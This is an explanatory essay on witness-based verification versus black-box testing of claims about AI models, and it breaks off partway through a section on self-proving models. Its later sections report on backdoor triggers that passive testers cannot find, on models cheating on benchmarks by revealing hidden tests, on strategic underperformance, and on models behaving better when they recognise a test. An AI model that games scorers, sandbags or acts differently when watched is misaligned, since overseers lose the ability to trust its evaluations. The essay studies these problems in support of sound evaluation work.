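# Witness-based verification of claims about AI behaviour, compared with black-box testing

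## What a witness is, and which claims can have one

A witness is evidence that comes with a claim and lets a checker confirm it without trusting whoever made it. The idea comes from mathematics and computer science, where a computation may be too long for anyone to repeat. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers make many claims about their models (a test score, a low rate of harmful answers, a promise that a model won't reveal a secret), and outsiders mostly have to believe them or test the models themselves.

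The equation 2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4 is a witness for the claim that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60 is 4. The checker first divides 212 and 60 by 4 and gets 53 and 15 with no remainder, so 4 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger. Any number that divides both 212 and 60 also divides 2 × 212 and 7 × 60, so it divides their difference, 4, and can't be larger than 4. Two divisions and one line of arithmetic are enough to verify the claim, whether the equation came from a mathematician, a buggy program or a guess.

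Euclid's algorithm produces such equations if its steps are recorded. It divides 212 by 60, leaving a remainder of 32, then 60 by 32, leaving 28, then 32 by 28, leaving 4, which divides 28 exactly. Reading the steps backwards gives 4 = 32 − 28 = 2 × 32 − 60 = 2 × 212 − 7 × 60. Computer scientists call a program that outputs a witness with every answer a certifying algorithm. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) uses the greatest common divisor as its running example.

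### Provers, verifiers and specifications

The prover makes the claim and supplies the witness. For claims about AI, the prover is usually the model or its owner. The verifier is the party or program that checks the witness against an exact statement, called the specification, and accepts or rejects it. In the example, the specification is that 4 divides 212 and 60, and no larger integer divides both. A certificate is a witness packaged so that third parties can check it later.

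Such an arrangement is worth having if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover whose claim is true. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim whatever the prover does. The divisor check has both properties with certainty. An honest prover can always find a suitable equation with Euclid's algorithm. A prover who claims that the answer is 8 fails at the first division. One who claims 2 passes both divisions but then needs whole numbers s and t with 212s + 60t = 2, which don't exist because the left side is always a multiple of 4.

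Many protocols allow a small chance of error. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the verifier picks its questions at random and accepts true claims with probability 1. Whatever the provers answer, it accepts a false claim with probability at most some constant c below 1. Repeating the protocol with fresh randomness can make this probability arbitrarily small. If c is one half, twenty rounds reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

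The verifier has to be right. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes a program that finds maximum matchings in graphs (the largest possible sets of edges in which no two share an endpoint). The program's description and code fill 15 pages. Its checker fits on one, and people assumed that such short, simple code was correct. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove it correct by machine, they found that the checker never tested whether the edges in the supposed matching belonged to the graph. They then formally verified the checkers but not the complicated algorithms. A bug in the algorithm may still leave the user without an answer, because no acceptable witness turns up, but a correct checker won't accept a wrong answer.

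Black-box testing judges a system only by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. The tester can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, or red-teaming, which is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which the system fails. For example, someone could test a divisor program on a thousand pairs of numbers with known answers. A perfect score would be evidence that the program is reliable, and statistics can tell us how strong that evidence is, but it would not prove the program's answer for the next pair. By contrast, the equation above proves one answer but gives no information about the program's next one.

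### Things that resemble witnesses

An explanation helps a reader understand a claim, but a fluent explanation can accompany a false claim. For example, "Both numbers are even, so the answer is 2" sounds like a reason even if the answer is wrong. Some explanations contain a full proof, but then the proof establishes the claim and the fluency adds no evidence.

A log records what a program did, but its owner may have falsified it. Even a genuine log showing that the program printed "4" doesn't establish that 4 is correct. A digital signature establishes that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file's contents are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box access" to mean full visibility into a model's weights, architecture, training data and internal components. Such access allows inspection,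 but even a person with the complete source code of a divisor program still has to work out whether the program is right, and for a large neural network this is most of the problem. Checking a witness, by contrast, often requires no access to the prover's internal workings.

Logs and signatures are still useful. A signature, for example, is an excellent witness for the claim "the holder of this key approved this file". Whether an object counts as a witness depends on the claim it is meant to support, and people go wrong when they treat evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a larger one.

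The terms "prover" and "verifier" go back to 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. LEDA's developers adopted certifying algorithms around 1995, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). In the same decade, proof-carrying code applied a similar idea to software safety. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the host's rules, and the host checks the proof before running the program. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) brought the phrase "verifiable claims" into AI policy.

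In 2020, Brundage and colleagues deliberately used "verifiable claim" loosely, to mean a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and arguments. Their examples included "the cloud services on which our AI systems run are secure" and a promise not to sell systems intended to cause harm. They listed audit trails, interpretability research, secure hardware and red-team exercises among the ways to support such claims, and conceded in a footnote that "not all important claims admit verification". In their 2026 follow-up on auditing, they were stricter about trust. They graded audits by four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out material deception by the audited company, and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. A red-team exercise that finds nothing can support a claim in the loose 2020 sense, but it is not a witness, and the reason has more to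 do with logic than with how diligent the red team was.

### Showing a failure and showing that there is none

The claim "there is an input on which the model fails" has a short witness, which is a transcript of the input and the failing output. The verifier checks it by running the model on the same input. This requires a specification that defines failure and a way to reproduce the output. A language model that picks its words partly at random may give a different output the second time, so the verifier also needs the random seed or other evidence that the model produced the transcript.

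The claim that no such input exists covers every input, so transcripts can settle it only if they include every possible input. That is feasible only for tiny systems. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^100 possible prompts of twenty pieces.

Logicians have studied this asymmetry longest in formulas built from true-or-false variables. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, that assignment is a witness, and it is never longer than the list of variables. If no assignment does, the standard proof is a resolution refutation, a chain of deductions from the formula to a contradiction, which can be exponentially longer than the formula. Other proof systems might do better, but Czerner and colleagues note that one with short, quickly checkable proofs for every unsatisfiable formula exists only if unsatisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose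 "yes" always has a short witness. The class co-NP contains the questions whose "no" always has one. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The same problem arises for neural networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks of the common ReLU type, in which each unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones to zero. Deciding whether some input in a given region drives the output of such a network into a forbidden region is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, even when no layer is more than four units wide. When the answer is yes, an input that can be written down in reasonable space proves it. Deciding the opposite claim, that no input in the region produces a forbidden output, is therefore co-NP-complete. If every true claim of this kind had a short witness, NP and co-NP would be the same class.

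Verification is harder when the network runs repeatedly on its own output, as it does when steering a machine step by step. Bournez and colleagues show that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide whether the system ever reaches the forbidden region. A failure still has a finite witness, consisting of the starting point and the number of steps. It follows that no sound system of finite, checkable proofs can cover every true claim of safety. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers do not have, so it describes the general difficulty better than it describes any particular product.

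Some claims about all inputs have short witnesses. In the divisor example, "no integer above 4 divides both numbers" covers infinitely many integers, and a single equation proves it. Graph connectivity also has short witnesses, as Alkassar and colleagues set out. To show that a graph is connected, the prover supplies a tree of its edges that reaches every vertex. To show that it is not, the prover supplies a group of vertices with no edge to the rest. In each case, a mathematical result makes it unnecessary to search every possibility. The complexity results concern the worst case, so particular networks may still have short proofs of good behaviour. But unless NP equals co-NP, no method can supply a short proof for every network that behaves well.

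Interaction partly solves the problem of enormous refutations. In the protocol of Czerner and colleagues, the verifier asks random questions about the refutation instead of reading it. On formulas with up to 250 variables, this cut the verifier's running time by several orders of magnitude compared with a conventional checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver. The full protocol also assumes either two provers who cannot confer or one that answers certain questions as if it had no memory, and the verifier cannot check either condition. Somebody must also have the refutation, and for a claim about a large AI model, usually nobody does.

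An existence claim can also contain a claim about all inputs. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, a pattern planted by whoever tampered with the training. Naming the trigger is not enough to prove the claim "There is a trigger that forces this output whatever else the input contains", because the verifier must still establish that the trigger works on every input that might contain it. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding such claims, for triggers built from a finite set of values, is one level above NP and co-NP in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. A security team usually doesn't need to prove this much. If adding a pattern to one input flips the output when it should not, the transcripts with and without the pattern are enough to show a fault.

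### What the model can do and what it cannot

The same asymmetry applies to claims about ability. The factors are a perfect witness for the claim "The model can factor this 200-digit number", because anyone can multiply them to check. In general, a demonstration shows an ability, but when a task allows lucky guesses, one success is weaker evidence and the claim should include how often the model succeeds.

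The claim "the model cannot do this" covers every prompt, every tool and all the extra training that somebody might try. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2024 that elicitation made a much larger difference on certain tasks than switching between model versions. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation describes only one testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the conditions under which they obtained them.

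A model might also perform worse on a test than it can. *Restricting the Model* cites work in which models strategically underperform on tests meant to characterise them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the general argument for abilities to tell things apart. A system that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a system that lacks the ability, so a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating. That assumption may be reasonable for a given model, but a verifier who relies on it is again trusting the prover.

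A red-team attack is a witness if it succeeds but not if it fails. Researchers who verify neural networks take this for granted. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the report on their annual tool competition, notes that a search for a counterexample may fail even when the property is false. Failed attacks may still reasonably lower our estimate of the danger, by an amount that depends on the attackers' skill.

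### Five claims about an AI system

Whether the claim "this answer is correct" can have a witness depends on whether correctness has been specified exactly enough to check. For a divisor, a factorisation or a satisfying assignment, there is an exact statement to check, and the witness is short. For a mathematical theorem, the witness is a formal proof that a small program can check line by line. Researchers have also trained models to supply their own witnesses. Nobody has written a specification that a checker could apply to "this is the best treatment for the patient" or "this summary is fair", so these claims cannot yet have a witness.

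To verify that a score came from a particular model, the evidence has to tie together the weights, the test questions and the outputs. If the weights are public, they serve as the witness along with the questions and the random seeds, because a verifier can rerun the benchmark. If the weights are secret, the owner can publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it. The owner can then supply a succinct proof, a short cryptographic proof that the committed model produced those outputs. Hardware attestation requires less computation. A chip signs a statement about its identity and what it was running, and the verifier trusts the chip's maker instead of the model's owner. Even a flawless proof establishes only where the score came from, not how many worse runs the owner threw away or whether customers get the same model.

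The claim "Harmful outputs are under 1% of traffic" is about an average, so no single transcript can confirm or refute it. In a month with ten million responses, the claim is still true if 99,999 are harmful. The complete log, with every response labelled, would be a witness, though an unwieldy one, if the verifier could trust that the log was complete and the labels were right. Checking a random sample takes far less work and introduces a small probability of error, but the verifier has to choose the sample from a log that the owner committed to beforehand. Otherwise the owner could leave out harmful responses. "Harmful" also needs a definition that two labellers would apply in the same way. Finally, the claim covers a past month, and a log of September's traffic proves nothing about October's, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry an explicit period of validity.

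For decades, computer security has had an exact version of the claim that a model never reveals a given secret. It is called non-interference, and it requires that any two inputs that differ only in the secret produce identical outputs. Two such inputs with different outputs are a short witness to a violation, but there is generally no known short witness to compliance. Wurm proves that deciding compliance for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, by building from any logical formula a network whose output is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Inspecting the wiring is enough if the secret never enters the model or if every connection from it has weight zero, but neither is true when a company puts a password into its chatbot's hidden instructions.

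Wurm points out that the exact version is also the wrong thing to ask of a trained model. If the secret was correlated with anything else in the training data, the network will almost certainly pick up some trace of it and fail the test, though usually by too little to matter in practice. People want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret. This property is more sensible but harder to decide, as it is a level higher in the hierarchy of difficulty.

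A verifier can sometimes refute the claim that a model's stated reason was its real reason, but confirming it is harder. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text is more output from the same system, so it counts as an explanation in the sense above and is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. Suppose that a model recommends rejecting a loan application and cites the applicant's income. If the recommendation flips when only the applicant's name changes, the name mattered, and the stated reason was at best incomplete. To confirm the claim, the verifier would have to exclude every unmentioned influence, which again means establishing something about all possible changes to the input. The verifier would first need a specification of what "the real reason" means for a computation spread over billions of numbers. There is no agreed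 specification, and full access to the weights does not supply one.

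## What black-box testing can establish

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a model fails, but it can't show that the model never fails. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent tests on randomly chosen inputs is (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that bound is 0.1%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

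The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If the failure rate were 0.1% or more, 3,000 tests would all pass at most one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model fails less than 0.1% of the time, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

For many purposes this is a good guarantee. It holds for any system, however complicated, and the tester needs nothing from the owner except answers to queries and some assurance that customers get the same model. But showing that failures are very rare takes many tests. A 0.001% ceiling on the failure rate requires 300,000 tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed for the 0.1% ceiling from 3,000 to about 4,740. A cooperative prover can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs, and researchers have also tried to estimate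 very rare failures from a model's weights.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the scorer detects every failure, and that the model will receive the same mix of inputs in use as in testing. All three assumptions can fail for language models.

It is easy to write tests that aren't independent. A tester who needs 3,000 prompts may write 30 templates and fill in the blanks. If all the prompts from one template pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 30 tests, and the ceiling on the failure rate is nearly 10%. Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long worried about this. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

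Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked through examples from nuclear safety and self-driving cars. An assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system may end up with even less after a long run of successes, and in some scenarios a record with no failures is less reassuring than one with a few. This is because strongly correlated tests also produce long runs of successes, so a record with no failures can be a sign that the tests were all alike. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming the tests were independent was the cautious choice.

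In 2024, policy researchers debated how much an audit could rely on queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of the system's internals. It also described the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary but insufficient. The guarantee is harder to defend, because it depends on the model receiving similar inputs in practice and handling them in the same way.

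### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how wrong a tester can be when the inputs in deployment differ from the test inputs. It is a single-author preprint from February 2026, but a reader can check its main argument by hand.

Suppose a model has a trigger. On inputs that contain it, the model's average loss (the harm it does, on a scale from 0 to 1) differs by L from its average loss on other inputs. A test input contains the trigger with probability at most ε, and an input in use contains it with probability at least δ, where δ > ε. On every input without the trigger, the model produces the same output as a safe model. The tester draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, sees only the outputs, and has no samples of the inputs in use.

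The tester now has to estimate the model's average loss in use, without knowing whether it is the safe model or the one with the trigger. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test input contains the trigger. The outputs are then the same for both models, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. But the true answers are at least δL apart. Whatever number the tester picks, it will be wrong by at least δL/2 on average across the two models. Srivastava's proof takes a less economical route and ends with half of that:

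expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The bound applies to whichever of the two models the tester estimates worse.

For example, suppose the trigger occurs in one in 100,000 test inputs and one in five inputs once the model is in use, so that ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.2. Let L = 1, meaning the model is harmless without the trigger and does maximum harm with it. After m = 10,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is about 0.905, so the tester has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. If the tester sees no failures, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below 0.03%, which is true of the test distribution, but the model does harm on 20% of inputs in use. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the tester would need about 300,000 tests.

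The gap between ε and δ can arise without deception. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that engineers tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. A tester who thinks of snow can test for this with a few hundred snowy drives. The bound applies only to a tester who keeps drawing from the original distribution.

Srivastava also proves a much weaker bound for adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.000002 with the numbers above, some 20,000 times smaller than the bound for the passive tester. To defeat adaptive search, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same small chance of hitting one. But ordinary users then hit them just as rarely on average, and δ is no larger than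 ε. For users to meet a trigger often while adaptive testers can't find it, somebody on the deployment side has to know something that the testers don't. Srivastava shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, a party with a secret key can in principle set off the bad behaviour at will in a model that no feasible black-box tester could tell from a safe one.

Triggers in real models may be easier to find. People who plant them often choose a phrase or a symbol, and a tester can try many of those. Defenders against backdoors also exploit regularities. Some look for inputs that cluster together in the network's internal activity, and others alter an input slightly and watch how the output changes. Srivastava lists several such defences and explains why each would fail against the worst-case construction, which has none of these regularities. Srivastava also acknowledges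 that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain triggers of this kind. The assumption that the model is indistinguishable from a safe one whenever the trigger is absent also seems too strong for most trained networks.

Srivastava recommends looking inside the model, and proves that the risk can be measured with a probe (a detector that reads the network's internal state and guesses whether the trigger is active). However, the theorem assumes the auditor has samples of the inputs the model receives in use. To estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 39,500 such samples, even if the probe is perfect. A black-box tester with the same kind of samples and a reliable scorer could run the model on them and would need only 738, by the standard inequality that Srivastava also uses. In this theorem, the probe therefore adds very little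 to the benefit of having realistic inputs.

Parts of the preprint need another round of checking. In the extension to triggers with weaker effects, a formula falls to zero where it is supposed to match the main theorem, and the proof about probes includes an abandoned calculation. Neither problem affects the bound for passive testers, which is sound. How much that bound matters in practice depends on how far ε and δ differ, which the tester usually can't measure without usage data.

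### Faulty tasks and faulty scorers

A scorer that misses failures raises the upper bound that the 3/n rule gives for the failure rate. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 tests with no detected failures give an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. In practice nobody knows what fraction the scorer catches, and it may also mark good answers as failures.

The best-documented cases come from programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks it to change the code. The model succeeds if its change passes tests that it can't see. To remove faulty problems, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three engineers on each, and produced a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI, which had organised that review, abandoned the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*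 (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed immediately if it gave the function another name or didn't include it. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work beyond what was described. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty.

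These faults made models look worse than they were, but OpenAI also found one that made them look better. Its researchers had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID. Such a model may pass a test because it has seen the answer, and OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems were more likely to solve them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

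OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249 (34.1%). Besides the faults seen in the older benchmark, they found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories,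 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Copying from a commit history is an example of scorer exploitation, in which a model gets the score without doing the task. Scorer exploitation can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

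METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considered none of these numbers robust, so although it is an independent tester, it had to rely partly on evidence from the developer. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

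The rate of cheating is hard to measure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Over 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time on a different set of tempting tasks. Each figure applies only to a given model on a given set of tasks, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions matters too.

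### Models that recognise a test

Even with good tasks and a good scorer, a test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

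These numbers depend on how the researchers ask. A fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by as much as 0.08, and all the models tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use. The method also assumes that a model answers honestly when asked whether it can spot a test. It measures only what a model can do when asked, and the same model might never consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave no differently.

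In Srivastava's terms, the trigger would be any sign that the situation is real, and δ could be close to 1. But a model that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes, so if it misbehaved whenever a conversation looked real, it would misbehave in tests far more often than once in 100,000. It could lower the risk of detection by misbehaving only when it was nearly certain the conversation was real, but it would then misbehave less often.

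Some evidence shows that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In a task that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line at the start saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only dropped from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it is worrying because a tester would see a better-behaved model than the user gets.

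Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar real programming sessions, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found this even though the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The likely reason is that the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are few.

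Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity during simulated audits and a judge model scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from the company's documentation that this happened in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, so a reader can't correct for the effect. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi similarly observes that evaluation awareness is much higher than before in Google's newest model, and that the evidence about its effect is mixed.

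*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises two other studies that found small effects. Knecht and colleagues found that the awareness a model expresses has limited influence on its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, though this result dates from 2025 and may not hold for newer models. Counting what models say about being tested may also miss awareness they don't express. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a certain programming notation more often when a task looked like a test. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0 percentage points in its use of the notation remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Because the models were trained to behave this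 way, the experiment shows that unexpressed awareness can affect behaviour, but not how common this is.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind don't show how it behaves otherwise. Three thousand clean results bound the failure rate under suspicion, and a million would only bound that same rate more tightly. The tester can't correct for this with a safety margin either, because suspicion could raise or lower the failure rate. Tests can be drawn from real conversations to make them harder to detect, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that its models can spot even these if the simulated replies from tools contain inconsistencies. The company also monitors behaviour in actual use, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures that a fixed test would miss.

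### Benchmarks that carry their own witnesses

A model may fail a task because it is too weak or because nobody could have passed with the information provided. The SWE-bench audits took dozens of engineers to distinguish these two explanations. A benchmark designer can rule out the second by supplying a witness that the task is solvable.

Each SWE-bench problem comes with a witness of sorts, the original human repair, which passes the hidden tests. This proves that some change to the code passes, but not that somebody who had read only the description could have written it. The person who wrote `get_annotation`, for example, knew the function's name. A useful witness has to be a solution written under the same restrictions as the model's.

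*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) is a benchmark with witnesses of this kind. It contains 47 simulated cases, called worlds, based on real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care. In one, the patient needs a walker. The agent must find out which insurer pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier, and it must have the patient's consent before sharing any records. The simulated clinics and insurers give information only when the agent asks.

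A language model turns each case into a graph of parties, facts and possible actions, and two programs then check it. The first has access to the whole graph. It works backwards from the required outcomes to find what is relevant. Then it starts with what the agent knows on the first day and repeatedly adds every fact, document and permitted action that becomes available. It stops when it has reached all the outcomes or can add nothing more. The search is quick because facts stay known and no permitted action blocks another route, so the program doesn't have to compare different orders of events. The result is a route through the case, between 2 and 45 operations long.

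Such a route might still depend on information available only to a program with access to the whole graph. The second program therefore restarts the case and follows the route using only the tools and information an agent would have. It must reach every outcome within the 150-action limit without doing anything forbidden. The designers then add obstacles such as delays, deadlines and irrelevant parties, rerun both checks after each change, and keep the change only if the case remains solvable.

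Verified routes make failures easier to interpret. In nine of the hard worlds, none of the 14 models that Vasudevan and colleagues tested managed a fully correct run. The route for each world shows that such a run is possible under the simulation's own rules. Without these witnesses, a reader would suspect that the nine worlds were broken. When the researchers gave the routes to two of the models, the models' rates of fully correct runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%, so these models could mostly carry out a plan that they couldn't find for themselves.

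The witness shows only that the task can be solved, not that the route is the shortest or that the simulation matches how insurers behave. It also doesn't cover the language model that translates an agent's requests into actions in the simulation. The researchers checked this translator separately on requests from the verified routes, but they did not measure its accuracy in the runs themselves. Another 134 rules of conduct require judgement about the transcript and are not included in the score.

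The benchmark also checks each action as it happens, so it catches rule violations that a tester would miss by looking only at the outcome, such as whether the patient got the walker. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached all the required outcomes, but in 254 of those (28%) the agent broke a rule, most often by acting without a required permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of all its runs.

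## Witnesses for a single answer

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, but someone who asks one question wants to know whether that answer is right. Certifying algorithms address this problem by returning a witness w with each answer y to an input x. A simple checker accepts the answer only if w proves that y is correct for x.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) begins with the problem of testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that someone can colour its points red and green so that every edge joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the user can't tell whether it is right. A certifying program also gives the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of edges if the answer is no. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so an odd loop would force its starting point to be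 both red and green.

The checker confirms that the loop's edges exist and counts them. To trust the result, the user has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring. The method is complete because every graph without a colouring contains an odd loop, but only the designer, who has to find a witness for every input, needs to know this.

As with the divisor equation, the checker's acceptance proves the answer correct only for this x. But the checker can run on every graph, whereas an ordinary tester needs graphs with known answers. Mehlhorn's slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, point out that the owner can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker. If the checker rejects, either the answer or the witness is faulty, and the user has to discard the answer even though it may be right.

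McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made to certify its answers in a weak sense without slowing it much. Their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a large neural network, so the theorem doesn't help there. Someone still has to find a suitable kind of witness for each problem.

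Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in 1996, applies the idea to untrusted programs. Suppose a host operating system publishes a rule that it will run such a program only if the program never reads memory outside its own area. The host scans each program and derives a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the rule on every run. The supplier must attach a proof of that formula. The host checks the proof once and can then run the program without monitoring it. If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives a different formula, and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still works, the altered program still obeys the rule.

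Here the "answer" is a program, and the witness covers every input the program will receive. This is feasible because the program is short and the rule is modest. A proof that a program stays within its own memory doesn't show that it computes the right result. If an AI model wrote the program, the proof covers all runs of that program but not the next program the model writes.

### Models that prove their own answers

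A neural network can learn to produce witnesses for its answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call such a network a self-proving model. It gives an answer, then replies to questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer.

The verifier is a fixed, efficient program that people wrote for one task and proved sound by ordinary mathematics. It doesn't depend on which model it is checking. Soundness means that for every input x, every wrong answer y and every prover, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s, the soundness error. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code.

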